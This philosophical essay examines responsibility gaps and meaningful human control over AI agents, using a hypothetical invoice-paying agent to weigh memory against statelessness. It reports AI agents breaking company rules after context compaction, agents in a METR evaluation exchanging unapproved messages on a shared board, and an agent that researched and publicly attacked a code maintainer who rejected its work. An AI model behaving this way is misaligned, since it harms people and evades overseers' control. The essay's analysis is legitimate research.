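Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to answer for what they do. He thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

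Sparrow grants that if a weapon is merely unpredictable, the officer may still be responsible, as with artillery. He therefore finds a responsibility gap only when a machine acts on ends that are in some sense its own. Matthias thinks unpredictability that comes from learning is enough to create one. His argument covers an agent that pays a fraudster because of a false note it wrote itself, while Sparrow's hardly applies.

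### Does the gap exist?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He disagrees with both the pessimists, some of whom want a moratorium on AI systems, and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can include new technological entities.

Tigard is right that people adapt their practices of blame to new things, and the tribunal that held Air Canada to its chatbot's promise needed no new theory. But a flexible practice can still blame the wrong person. In 2018 a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, lists the candidates for responsibility: the car's designers, the software engineers, the test driver, the legislators who allowed the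 car onto public roads, and Uber itself. Somebody can always pick a name from such a list, but Matthias was asking whether that person deserves the blame. And if adapting to new things means blaming the machine, Bryson would reject Tigard's answer.

Tigard is not alone in resisting alarm about responsibility gaps. Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that the gaps exist from people who accept that they exist but see little cause for concern. John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps are welcome because a machine can relieve people of certain choices that have no good answer. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, suggest that the debate repeats an older one about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment and blame.

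Part of the disagreement comes from using "responsibility" to mean several things. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, distinguish four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain to others what the system did, no public official who can explain it to a proper forum, or nobody able to meet their obligations to prevent harm. Matthias was writing about the first. A firm with no blameworthy employee could still owe its customers an explanation, or need to appoint somebody to prevent the next accident.

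In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous robots do. That would give the public someone to blame, but it wouldn't make that person any more able to prevent the next unlawful attack.

Engineers don't have to wait for philosophers to settle whether responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp (2022) points out in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that even if somebody is always responsible, designers should still make sure that the right person has the kind of control that responsibility requires.

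### Where the idea of meaningful human control came from

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, traces the phrase "meaningful human control" to a 2013 text by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons. The principle is that humans, not computers, should ultimately control decisions about lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. It attracted wide agreement among scholars and governments, partly because the usual requirement, a "human in the loop", was so weak that a soldier who pressed a button by reflex whenever a light came on would meet it.

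The campaigners and diplomats had no detailed account of what made control meaningful. Some scholars insisted that an operator must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens. Others thought it was enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They say that meaningful control must meet two conditions, called tracking and tracing.

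They borrowed the basis from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who wrote that people need "guidance control" to be responsible for their own actions. It has two parts. First, the process in the person that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances it would recognise strong reasons and act on them. An agoraphobic man who can't make himself go out to help somebody in the street recognises the reason but can't act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own, which means that she sees that her decisions affect the world and that other people may react to her because of them. For example, someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result.

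This is a compatibilist theory, meaning that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes fully explain them. On this theory, responsibility depends on how the process leading to an action works, so the process can include a machine, and the question is what that machine must be like. If responsibility depended instead on a special human power outside ordinary causation, handing a decision to a machine might end it immediately.

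### Tracking

Tracking adapts the first part of guidance control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of its situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain "respond" with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who said that someone knows a fact only if their belief would have been different had the fact been different. A thermometer tracks the temperature because a different temperature would have produced a different reading. A weapon tracks the presence of children near a target only if it would detect children when they were there and not when they weren't.

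Their best example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program was relying on the snow. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results therefore don't prove tracking, because tracking depends on how the system would behave if circumstances changed.

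Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons count, as long as they are human reasons. A self-driving car should follow society's traffic rules even if its passenger disagrees with them. The condition also allows designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still satisfy the condition if it had a lane to itself.

They accept that a system under meaningful human control can do terrible things. Suppose a commander knows that her weapon can't comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say the weapon satisfies tracking, because it responds to her reasons, bad as they are, and that she is plainly to blame. Control of this kind keeps somebody responsible without ensuring a good outcome.

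### Tracing

Tracing adapts the second part. It uses an idea common in discussions of responsibility, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate with a drunk driver. The driver may be too drunk to control anything when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. We trace his responsibility to that choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, we would trace responsibility for the crash to that person.

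When a machine is involved, responsibility for an outcome can trace back through several people. In a split-second emergency, pilots normally defer to collision-avoidance systems that steer aircraft away from each other. A pilot can't redesign such a system in mid-air, but he has a duty to check beforehand, or have others check, that his equipment will let him do what he ought to do. If he fails to do so and then can't prevent a collision, his responsibility traces back to the missed check. If he did everything he should have and the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility traces back to them. Designers therefore also have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

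The condition requires at least one person in the design or use of the system who understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The organisation has the necessary knowledge and sense of duty, but no individual has both, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this arguably creates a responsibility gap.

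This is also why they don't think NATO's procedures are enough. A commander would need to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that particular place, how closely people must supervise it, whether staff could switch it off at once and whether an enemy could tamper with its software. An order that makes her responsible doesn't give her the understanding to make these judgments. They add that tracing is meant to ensure that people are able and motivated to prevent accidents, as well as to find who is to blame afterwards.

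The tracing condition doesn't specify what it means to "understand" a system. Kozlovski asks whether it is enough to know how the system typically behaves, or whether someone needs expert knowledge of its inner logic. He notes that the framework is deliberately vague here so that it can fit different settings. This is reasonable for a general theory, but tracing becomes easy to satisfy if knowing typical behaviour is enough, and perhaps nobody satisfies it for a large neural network if expert knowledge is required.

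### Whose reasons, and which kind?

Veluwenkamp finds a second ambiguity, this one in tracking. The reasons a system tracks can be motivating or normative. A motivating reason is the consideration that moves someone to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative reason. A system that responds to Alida's beliefs would then behave differently from one that responds to the weather.

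He argues that tracking must concern normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. A drug addict always acts on motivating reasons, which are the craving and the belief that the drug will satisfy it. He lacks control because he can't respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. If meaningful human control is appealing because of that theory, a system that merely follows what people want doesn't meet the tracking condition.

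Veluwenkamp acknowledges a drawback of this reading. Some moral theories, including many versions of consequentialism, hold that the same reasons apply to everyone. If so, a system that tracks one person's reasons tracks everybody's, and tracking can't help identify who is responsible. He concludes that anyone who wants to use tracking for this purpose must accept that different people can have different reasons.

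The normative reading also seems to have trouble with the case of the unlawful commander. Her weapon doesn't respond to the reasons that really apply to her, yet she is obviously to blame. The simplest fix is to count her decision to launch as part of the process. She could have responded to the law by not launching, so she and her weapon together could have responded to the right reasons, even though the weapon alone could not.

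### Turning the conditions into designs

Neither condition tells an engineer what to build. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, in work on what they call actionable properties, tried to close that distance by asking for four things:

1. People explicitly define the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate.
2. The people and the AI agents in the system have appropriate and mutually compatible representations, so that they don't work from conflicting pictures of the task.
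3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to that person's ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI agents do to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The third property does not allow a company to make a junior employee the supervisor, and so the person to blame, without giving them real power to intervene. Calvert describes a model for automated cars that goes further by scoring how much meaningful control each person involved can exert.

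Other critics say the phrase has too many meanings to guide anyone. Kozlovski reports that the phrase remains vague and contested in the legal debate and cites Jovana Davidovic and Scott Robbins among those who have written about the problem. Calvert also finds that interpretations diverge. In the weapons literature, he describes one framework that centres on the operator and another author who thinks control is spread across the whole chain of military decisions. Writers who adopt the Delft theory don't always agree about its terms either. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the core purpose of tracking as identifying traces of human behaviour or control in a complex chain, which is closer to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing.

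The complaint is fair. If meaningful control means that an operator approves each important action, an agent that works through the night while everyone sleeps is not under meaningful control, but on the Delft account it might be. So two people could both demand meaningful human control and disagree about whether to allow such an agent.

### Autonomy and memory

The Delft account sets no limit on how autonomous a machine may be. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that the account applies even to fully autonomous machines, which no human steers, and describe it as "a control philosophy, not an operational control theory". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought that the robotic weapons of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if they could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, and they doubted that commanders then could satisfy the tracing condition. But they allowed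 that highly autonomous weapons might meet the conditions in future, given technical and institutional advances and proper limits on their use.

Neither condition includes a requirement about memory. Whether a system meets them depends on how it responds to reasons and who understands it, so a persistent agent could in principle meet them where a stateless design fails. Anyone who wants to withhold memory to keep people in control therefore has to show that memory makes one of the conditions harder to meet, but memory often makes the tracking condition easier to meet.

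Suppose a manager uses a stateless AI agent to book her travel. On Monday she tells it that she no longer flies on Sundays, and on Wednesday it books her a Sunday flight. It would have made the same booking if she had said on Monday that she loved flying on Sundays, so it fails Nozick's test. Her reason makes no difference to what the system does, so the system isn't tracking it. An agent that kept a note of Monday's conversation could have passed.

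The gap between an immediate instruction and its purpose makes this worse. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. A driver's proximal reason for steering right is to leave the motorway, and her more distal reasons include getting home and being rested for work tomorrow. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies tracking and tracing to AI agents and finds both conditions more demanding there than in their original formulations. It emphasises that an agent can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. The travel agent might find the cheapest flight to Oslo, as asked, but one that lands after the meeting the manager is travelling for. If she mentioned the meeting only last week, a stateless agent cannot take it into account unless somebody mentions it again.

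That person doesn't have to be the manager. Kozlovski explains that a "system" in this framework includes the surrounding people and institutions as well as the software. Her office could keep a profile of her preferences that only staff may edit, and the software could include it in every request. The agent would still be stateless, and the system as a whole would track her reasons. However, a person has to notice which reasons are worth writing down, and people often don't know this until something has gone wrong.

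Memory can also damage tracking. If the manager later changes her mind about Sundays and the agent keeps following its old note, her present reasons no longer affect what it does, just as they didn't when the agent forgot everything. A false note similarly keeps the agent from responding to the facts. Like the snow in the wolf photographs, a note usually goes along with the right answer, and it misleads the system when it doesn't. So tracking isn't a reason for or against memory in general, but it is a reason to prefer memory that people can correct and that the agent checks against the current facts.

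### Can anyone trace what an agent wrote to itself?

The case for withholding memory looks better under the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's states, as well as its actions, to be traceable to someone's proper understanding. An agent's notes are among its states, and if the agent writes and rewrites them itself, it may have states that no person ever wrote or read. A deployer who understood the agent well after testing it in January might not understand it in April, even though nobody has changed the software.

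The drunk driver case suggests that responsibility can trace back to the deployer's choice to switch on an agent that writes notes for itself, and perhaps to the choice not to read them, as it does to the pilot's missed check. This is quite convincing when the deployer could have expected that kind of harm. Everyone knows that drunk drivers crash, and a firm that runs a persistent agent can easily learn that attackers plant false notes. The argument is weaker for harms that nobody had reason to imagine. Matthias would add that a general warning isn't enough, because a manufacturer who knows that 97% of lifts perform almost optimally still can't predict which lift will strand a passenger.

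Matthias contrasted neural networks, which store what they learn in weights, with older "symbolic" programs, which store their knowledge as explicit facts and rules that people can inspect and correct. An agent's notes file is like the older programs in this respect, even though a neural network reads it. An argument from tracing therefore counts much more heavily against learning in the weights than against notes in plain language, provided that somebody reads the notes.

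Veluwenkamp distinguishes whether the appropriate person is responsible from whether we know who that person is, two worries that people often conflate. An agent's rewriting of its notes affects both. If it replaces an old note with a new one, there may be a person who ought to answer but no evidence to identify them. A complete log that the agent can neither edit nor read would help identify that person.

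*The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of work, AI-assisted ethics research. It treats tracing as the most important condition there, and focuses on whether the person directing the AI understood what it produced and endorses it as their own intellectual contribution. To let readers judge this, it proposes that authors disclose a record of the process and argue that the record meets set criteria. The record makes a false claim of understanding easier to expose, though it can't create understanding the author never had.

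Still, a stateless system isn't traceable by default. Kozlovski discusses a hiring manager called Herbert, who rejects a Black woman named April because an accredited software system recommended it. The system is biased against Black female applicants, but its reasoning is hidden, and Herbert justifiably believes that it isn't. The philosophers who devised the case argue that he isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he had no proper access to what he was really doing. The software needed no memory of earlier applicants to put him in that position, even though he was in the loop the whole time.

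## Does removing memory and continuity keep people responsible?

Herbert's case shows that a stateless design doesn't guarantee that somebody is responsible, though it might make that more likely. Several researchers have proposed AI systems with less memory, fewer goals or less autonomy than companies now want to give them, but nearly all of them were trying to solve a different problem.

### Who wants AI to carry less forward

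The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI could consist of many separate services, including services that develop new services. People who worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, have often pictured a single mind pursuing its own goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on a forum about AI risk, defines a service in Drexler's sense as a system that does a task with limited results, resources and time. Version A of the invoice agent fits that definition, but Version B doesn't because the firm set no end to its work.

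Drexler would still let AI learn. Using self-driving vehicles as his example, he describes pooling the experience of many copies and learning from it centrally, so that individual copies don't have to learn on their own. A developer could then test an improved version before releasing it. He prefers AI services to a superintelligent agent because he thinks people could control them more easily.

Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern deep learning, would remove memory more thoroughly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without acting on it. One part would generate theories to fit the observations, and the other would estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true. Every query would go to a "fresh instance" with no memory of earlier queries.

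In "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system poses a serious risk of escaping human control only if it combines intelligence, a range of possible actions, and a preference for some outcomes over others. A system that pursues a goal also needs some lasting state to keep track of it, and a system without memory between queries has nowhere to keep that state. Training could still build a goal into the weights, so they would also change how developers train the system. They expect some developers to keep building agents, so they would also use Scientist AI, their proposed non-agentic system, as a guardrail that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated risk of harm is too high.

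Two other proposals limit autonomy but place few limits on memory. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank systems on five levels of autonomy, starting with models whose output has no effect on what the program does next. They object to the top level, where a system can write and run new code beyond limits that people set beforehand, because such a system could override human control. They think risks to people, above all to their safety, grow as users give up more control.

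Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, distinguish three levels of autonomy, in which a system achieves objectives that people set, adapts to changes in its environment, or develops its own objectives. They oppose the highest level without "responsible human oversight", mainly because AI systems may acquire bad values and threaten humanity's existence. They link this oversight to meaningful human control, so they come closer than the others to an argument about responsibility.

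Version B writes no code and pursues the firm's objective, so neither group would ban it outright. Adewumi and colleagues would presumably want closer oversight than the firm gave it, though. Mitchell and colleagues even mention a use for memory, since an agent would probably have to record and compare its interactions to treat people consistently, although this creates surveillance risks.

In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), writing as head of Microsoft AI, predicted that companies would soon be able to build AI that convinces people it is conscious, even though it isn't. He feared that users would then campaign for AI rights and citizenship. He lists memory as one of the ingredients of such AI because it gives users a stronger sense of "another persistent entity" in the conversation.

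He still wants AI to have memory, since an AI that remembers and can do things is more useful. But he would remove claims to feelings or a wish for independence, and he would build in moments that break the illusion, perhaps as a legal requirement. His slogan is that we should build AI "for people; not to be a person".

None of these proposals depends on the claim that statelessness keeps people responsible, so defenders of that claim need their own argument, and there are at least four they could make. Statelessness might leave no machine to blame, make behaviour easier to predict, ensure that a person authorises each episode, or stop users from seeing the system as a person.

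### Two formulas

A stateless system determines each action from the current input alone:

*action = f(input)*

Here *f* stands for everything that stays fixed while the system is in use, such as the model's weights and the developer's instructions. A persistent agent also uses what it has stored, and it updates the store after each step:

*action = f(input, memory)*

*new memory = g(input, memory, action)*

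In Version A, the agent reads the invoice, the supplier's ledger entry and the clerk's request. In Version B, it also reads its notes, which depend on the emails it handled in earlier months, so the payment in month four may depend on anything it has read since the firm switched it on.

Memory makes an agent much harder to test. Suppose only ten kinds of email arrived. A tester could try all ten on a stateless system, but there are a million possible sequences of six emails, and a persistent agent might behave differently after each. Many sequences would leave the same notes, so the number of distinct cases would be smaller, but it can keep growing for as long as the agent runs.

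*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a language model as *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability of a continuation *y* given a prompt *x*, where θ are the weights. So *f* usually involves some chance. Version A might pay an invoice on one run and question the same invoice on the next. Being stateless only means that earlier runs don't change these probabilities.

### Leaving no machine to blame

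Blame seems to require a target that persists over time, as *Irresponsible Counselors* argued about chatbots that give advice. *Position* (2025), a paper on why language model agents differ from ordinary agents, makes a similar point about promises, since a language model will not recall its earlier commitments unless the user puts them back into the prompt. If no machine can be blamed, the blame may have to fall on people.

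The main objection is that ruling out the machine as a candidate for blame doesn't make any person responsible or weaken anyone's excuses. Sparrow ruled out the machine in his war-crime case and still found nobody to try.

Suppose the firm replaces Version B with a stateless agent that a timer starts every night. A forged invoice arrives with a new account number, and the agent pays it. The agent has no history that anyone could hold against it, but the clerks, the manager and the developer have much the same excuses as when the agent kept notes.

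Forgetting can also leave a promise with nobody to keep it. If the nightly agent emails a supplier that a late payment will arrive on Friday, the next night's run has no record of it. The supplier can complain only to the firm, as it should, but perhaps nobody there knows about the promise either. A tribunal could still hold the firm to it, as one held Air Canada to its chatbot's offer, but that would settle liability without identifying anyone who had failed to do their job.

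Bryson could reply that the firm's managers are responsible simply because they chose to run the system. If she is right, they were just as responsible for Version B, and wiping its memory doesn't make them any more so. If Matthias is right that people are responsible only for what they can control, wiping the memory helps only as far as it gives somebody more control. On either view, having no machine to blame doesn't in itself make people more responsible.

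A more modest version of the argument draws on Bryson's worry about moral hazard, since people may find it easier to blame a machine with a name and a history than one without. Experiments could test whether they do blame it more. Even so, a clerk could also use the excuse "the system paid it" for Version A.

The other three arguments are more promising because, in each, removing memory and continuity would change what people can foresee, what they decide, or whom they hold to account.

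### Making behaviour easier to predict

In Matthias's account, an operator takes on responsibility by running a machine within the limits its manual describes. Nobody can write a reliable manual for a machine that behaves differently each month. A stateless agent should be easier to describe, because its history can't change how it responds to a given input.

There is experimental evidence that stored memories change what agents do, even when the memories are true and nobody planted them. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 105 invented work tasks in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. In each task the model chose the settings for a software tool, with either no memories of the user, neutral memories, or memories that showed a personal trait, such as impatience or a love of bargains. The traits came from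 the user's private life and had no bearing on the task.

In one example, the user likes to skim novels, which is no reason to choose a "quick" check over a "comprehensive" one before merging a large product catalogue. The researchers looked for this kind of change by counting how often the model chose a worse value for an important setting than it did with no memories. Depending on the model, this happened on average 5% to 12% of the time with neutral memories and 38% to 83% of the time with memories that showed a trait.

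These figures describe a worst case, because Dabas and colleagues had an AI system write the scenarios and revise them several times to produce as much drift as possible. Some memories also shared words with the settings, so the researchers swapped in memories from other scenarios that didn't. The effect fell to 85% of its original size in one model and 41% in another, which is still substantial. The drift also persisted when the agents used three popular memory programs. These often stored a preference without its context, so a remark about holidays could come back as a general instruction.

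The problem also occurs with real tools. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 of them from 288 public servers, and their scanner flagged 608 as having settings that memories might influence. They then tried to induce drift in 50 flagged tools and 50 others, and succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the others. In the project tracker Linear, memories of a thrifty user led the model to change the priority of work on fraud from high to low.

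Version B could go wrong in the same way without any fraudster. Suppose its notes record that the finance manager hates waiting and always skips the instructions when she assembles furniture. The agent might then choose the faster of two checks on a new bank account, as though someone had told it to hurry, when nobody had. Dabas and colleagues found that such memories pushed one model's internal activity in the same direction as explicit orders did. They also found that neither telling models to ignore irrelevant memories nor filtering memories by relevance solved the problem completely.

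This is good evidence that testing an agent with an empty memory doesn't show a firm how the agent will behave three months later. A technology consultant writing in Mint drew the same lesson for managers, who tend to approve a system once and then check only that it still works. The low figures for neutral memories suggest that the content of the notes matters more than their existence, so a firm might get much of the benefit of forgetting by limiting what an agent may store.

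Predictability can also make somebody responsible. Suppose the firm sends Version A a thousand forged invoices in a trial, and the agent pays twenty of them. If the finance director sees this result and switches the agent on anyway, she has accepted a known risk, and she can't say later that no one could have foreseen the loss. The result stays relevant as long as the model, its instructions and the mix of invoices stay roughly the same.

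But she is in this position because she ran the trial and read the result. If nobody had tested Version A, nobody would have learned anything from its consistency. Herbert's software may have been consistently biased, and he had no way to know.

A stateless agent also repeats its mistakes, because it remembers nothing from earlier episodes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists this among the drawbacks of having no memory. A clerk can correct Version A on Monday and find the same error on Tuesday. The repetition is annoying, but it helps keep people responsible, because after the third duplicate payment the firm knows about the fault and has to choose whether to fix it. A strange payment by Version B, by contrast, might come from a combination of notes that never occurs again.

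### Having a person start every run

Version A pays under the login of the clerk who started it, so an investigator can identify her. This improves accountability, but she may not deserve the blame.

Suppose she handles 300 invoices in a working day of seven and a half hours, which gives her 90 seconds to open and check each one. If the screen shows only a supplier's name, an amount and a button, she is close to the soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on. A firm could cite her login to blame a loss on the person least able to prevent it.

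A closer look at the fraud suggests that the accounts staff matter more. In Version A, the email about the change of bank goes to them instead of the agent, because only they can edit the ledger. One of them has to type in the new account number, and the firm can require that person to phone the supplier first. If he skips the call, he is responsible for a recognisable failure in a job he understood.

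The protection here comes from the rule about who may change bank details, and the firm could apply the same rule to Version B. The agent could keep its notes, watch the inbox and work for months, but send every change of bank details to the accounts staff. The false note in month one would then do no harm in month four, because the agent would take the account number from the ledger. Conversely, a timer can start a thousand stateless runs while everyone is asleep. So whether an agent has memory doesn't determine whether a human approves what it does.

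A stateless agent forgets its task when it finishes, so it has to get the next one from somewhere. This creates regular points where a person could step in, but the firm has to put a person there, and software can supply the next task just as easily.

Scientist AI is the extreme case of this argument, because it can't make the payment. The firm might ask it how likely it is that the email about the new account came from the supplier. It might answer 60%, and a clerk would then decide whether to pay. If she pays without phoning the supplier to check, she is more responsible for the decision than if she had only pressed a button, since she knew the odds and could have phoned.

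Even this depends on how people use the system. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, and have other software carry out the answers. Feeding the results into the next question would also give the combined system a memory. So a firm that wanted Version B could build something similar from a system that its designers had made stateless to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues propose guardrails against such use, but they say that laws and treaties are needed too.

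### When users stop seeing a someone

Suppose Version B signs its emails "Sam, Accounts Payable" and remembers that a supplier's bookkeeper has just been on holiday. When a payment goes missing, the bookkeeper may spend two weeks writing to Sam before she phones the firm. If Sam had greeted her as a stranger each time, she would probably have realized sooner that she was writing to software and asked for a manager. Suleyman has roughly this in mind when he proposes moments that disrupt the illusion.

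This could help people get an answer from the right place, but it doesn't depend much on whether the system has memory. A developer can give a stateless system the same personality every time by writing the name Sam and a friendly manner into its fixed instructions. Email programs also tend to copy earlier messages below each reply, so a stateless agent would find the whole correspondence in its input, including the holiday, and could mention it as naturally as Version B. And Version B could keep all its notes while sending plain notices from an address marked as automated.

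Suleyman says that seemingly conscious AI will not arise by accident, because somebody has to combine the ingredients on purpose. In an IBM article, the company's AI ethics specialist Francesca Rossi is less confident that designers will notice they are creating the illusion of consciousness. They may add natural language, memory and empathy for separate, sensible reasons, she says, and the illusion appears when these come together. If she is right, removing memory would weaken the illusion, but a firm would also have to think about the AI's name, tone and use of "I".

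Suleyman is also mostly concerned with moral patients rather than moral agents. He fears that people will think they owe something to an AI system, such as a right not to be switched off. A person could believe that Sam has feelings and still hold the firm responsible for every payment, as we hold an owner responsible for a dog. Another person could see the software as a mere machine and still blame it, as people blame a satnav for a wrong turning. Changing what users believe about Sam affects whom they complain to, and perhaps whom they blame, but the finance manager had the same duty to check what the agent was writing whether or not anyone liked Sam.

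### How memory comes back

The arguments so far assume that the system really is stateless. But an agent that pays invoices acts on its surroundings and reads parts of them on its next run, so part of the new input in the formula may depend on the last action. If it does, the surroundings serve as the memory that the designer removed.

Suppose the firm improves Version A by letting it check whether an account has received money before. In March, a clerk overrides the warning about a new account, and a forged invoice gets paid. In April, the agent checks the account, finds the March payment and gives no warning. The agent has no notes and nobody has edited the ledger, but the bank's record of the fraudulent payment now makes the account look legitimate.

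The same can happen through a shared folder, a comment in a job-tracking program or a message to another agent. A purchasing agent might tell the invoice agent that an account "has been confirmed", then read that agent's report of the payment and treat it as further confirmation. The error could keep passing between them even if each agent forgot everything after every run. The research organisation METR later reported that during a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on a shared board that nobody had approved.

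Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system with hidden goals might work out its own situation from clues in the question, and so rebuild a kind of memory on each run. They suggest leaving any reference to the AI itself out of the question, or asking about an imaginary world in which its answers have no effect. Both are plausible for a system that answers scientific questions, but an invoice agent needs to know which firm it works for and what that firm has already paid.

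For practical purposes, a system is therefore stateless if its earlier actions can't change what it does now unless a person decides they should. Hardly any system that acts on the world would fully pass this test, because its actions have lasting effects that it may encounter later, such as a paid invoice. A firm can still list the ways an agent's output may return to it and decide which ones someone should check. A firm that only deletes the agent's notes file might think it had finished, and would have less reason to look at the bank records, where the agent's past payments still appear.

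### One long run

Version A's limit of one invoice per episode matters as much as the memory wipe. If the firm gave Version A a whole quarter's invoices as one task, a false conclusion from the fiftieth invoice could affect how it handles the three-thousandth.

Long runs also fill the model's context window. The software usually handles this through compaction, replacing the older part of the record with a summary, often written by a language model. The agent then continues with a shortened account of what it was told, so researchers can study what happens when an agent loses part of its instructions.

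In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents a rule early in a session, such as not to email anyone outside the company or not to spend more than $100 without approval. After the agents had worked through a long series of harmless steps, the user asked for something the rule forbade. Chen ran nine such tasks three times with each of seven models under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

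No agent broke a rule when the whole conversation was in view. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs. The rate was 59% for the two worst models and zero for the best. Whether the summary kept the rule seems to explain the difference. In a larger set of summarised runs, including some where an attacker had interfered, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but they broke 38% of the rules it dropped. When Chen cut the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules kept fell from 88% to 23%.

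The rules most at risk were those that only the organisation could have supplied. Agents broke company policies, such as the spending limit, in 50% of runs after compaction. Violations of general safety rules, such as not deleting a live database, rose by only 6 percentage points, probably because training had already taught the models to refuse. A firm's rule about phoning suppliers belongs with the company policies.

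This was a demanding test by a single author, with few runs of each combination, very tight summaries and a final request that always went against the rule. Ordinary work may look different. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined long programming tasks and found 12 runs in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule. In 10 of them it did so before any compaction, usually within about the first 30 of roughly 1,400 steps, so summaries can't explain those cases. Chen's result shows that losing a rule from the record can make an agent break it, but not how much of agents' misbehaviour comes from this.

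In Chen's experiment, agents that never received the rule broke it in 47% of runs. A stateless agent is in the same position whenever someone gave it a rule in an earlier episode and nobody has repeated it, as with the travel-booking agent that forgot about Sundays.

Chen also found that violations fell to zero in the main experiment when the software copied the rule word for word into the record after each compaction. In a separate check, agents with this fix still completed 99% of the permitted tasks. Rules also survived when they were in the system message, the fixed instructions that many programs keep out of the summary. A well-designed stateless agent can have the same protection, because the software sends its fixed instructions on every run. So the best arrangement in these experiments resembles a series of short runs, each starting with rules that people wrote and can read.

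The danger is greatest for rules that people give in passing. The finance manager may reasonably believe the agent is still following the instruction she gave in January. If a wipe or a summary has removed it, she has a good excuse when the agent pays the fraudster. The engineer who set the length of the summaries has one too, since he never knew about her rule. Unless the firm has made it somebody's job to keep the rules in place, forgetting can create a responsibility gap as well as prevent one.

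A summary can also add a permission or a restriction that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) finds that this sometimes happens when agents write a summary for themselves before continuing. In one experiment with two small models, a change to the prompt reduced the number of times agents asked about things they were already allowed to do from 485 to 178, across 3,840 matched pairs of episodes. There were 244 unauthorised actions without the change and 260 with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

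An agent halfway through the quarter's invoices might wrongly note that finance has approved a new account, then rely on that note to make a payment. This could happen even if no fraudster planted the note, and wiping the agent's memory at the end of the quarter would be too late to stop the payment. If the firm wants to rely on statelessness, it has to keep runs short enough for someone to check the agent's assumptions before the money leaves.

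## Do people shift blame onto AI agents?

The case for withholding agency from AI assumes that people would otherwise use agent-like machines to escape responsibility. Bryson said in her 2026 keynote that AI already often serves to blur accountability, but does not have to. Several recent studies provide evidence about whether people behave this way.

People do try to shift blame onto AI agents. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. According to Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the agent then researched him and published an article attacking him. It was running on OpenClaw, a platform whose agents can have persistent memory. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight.

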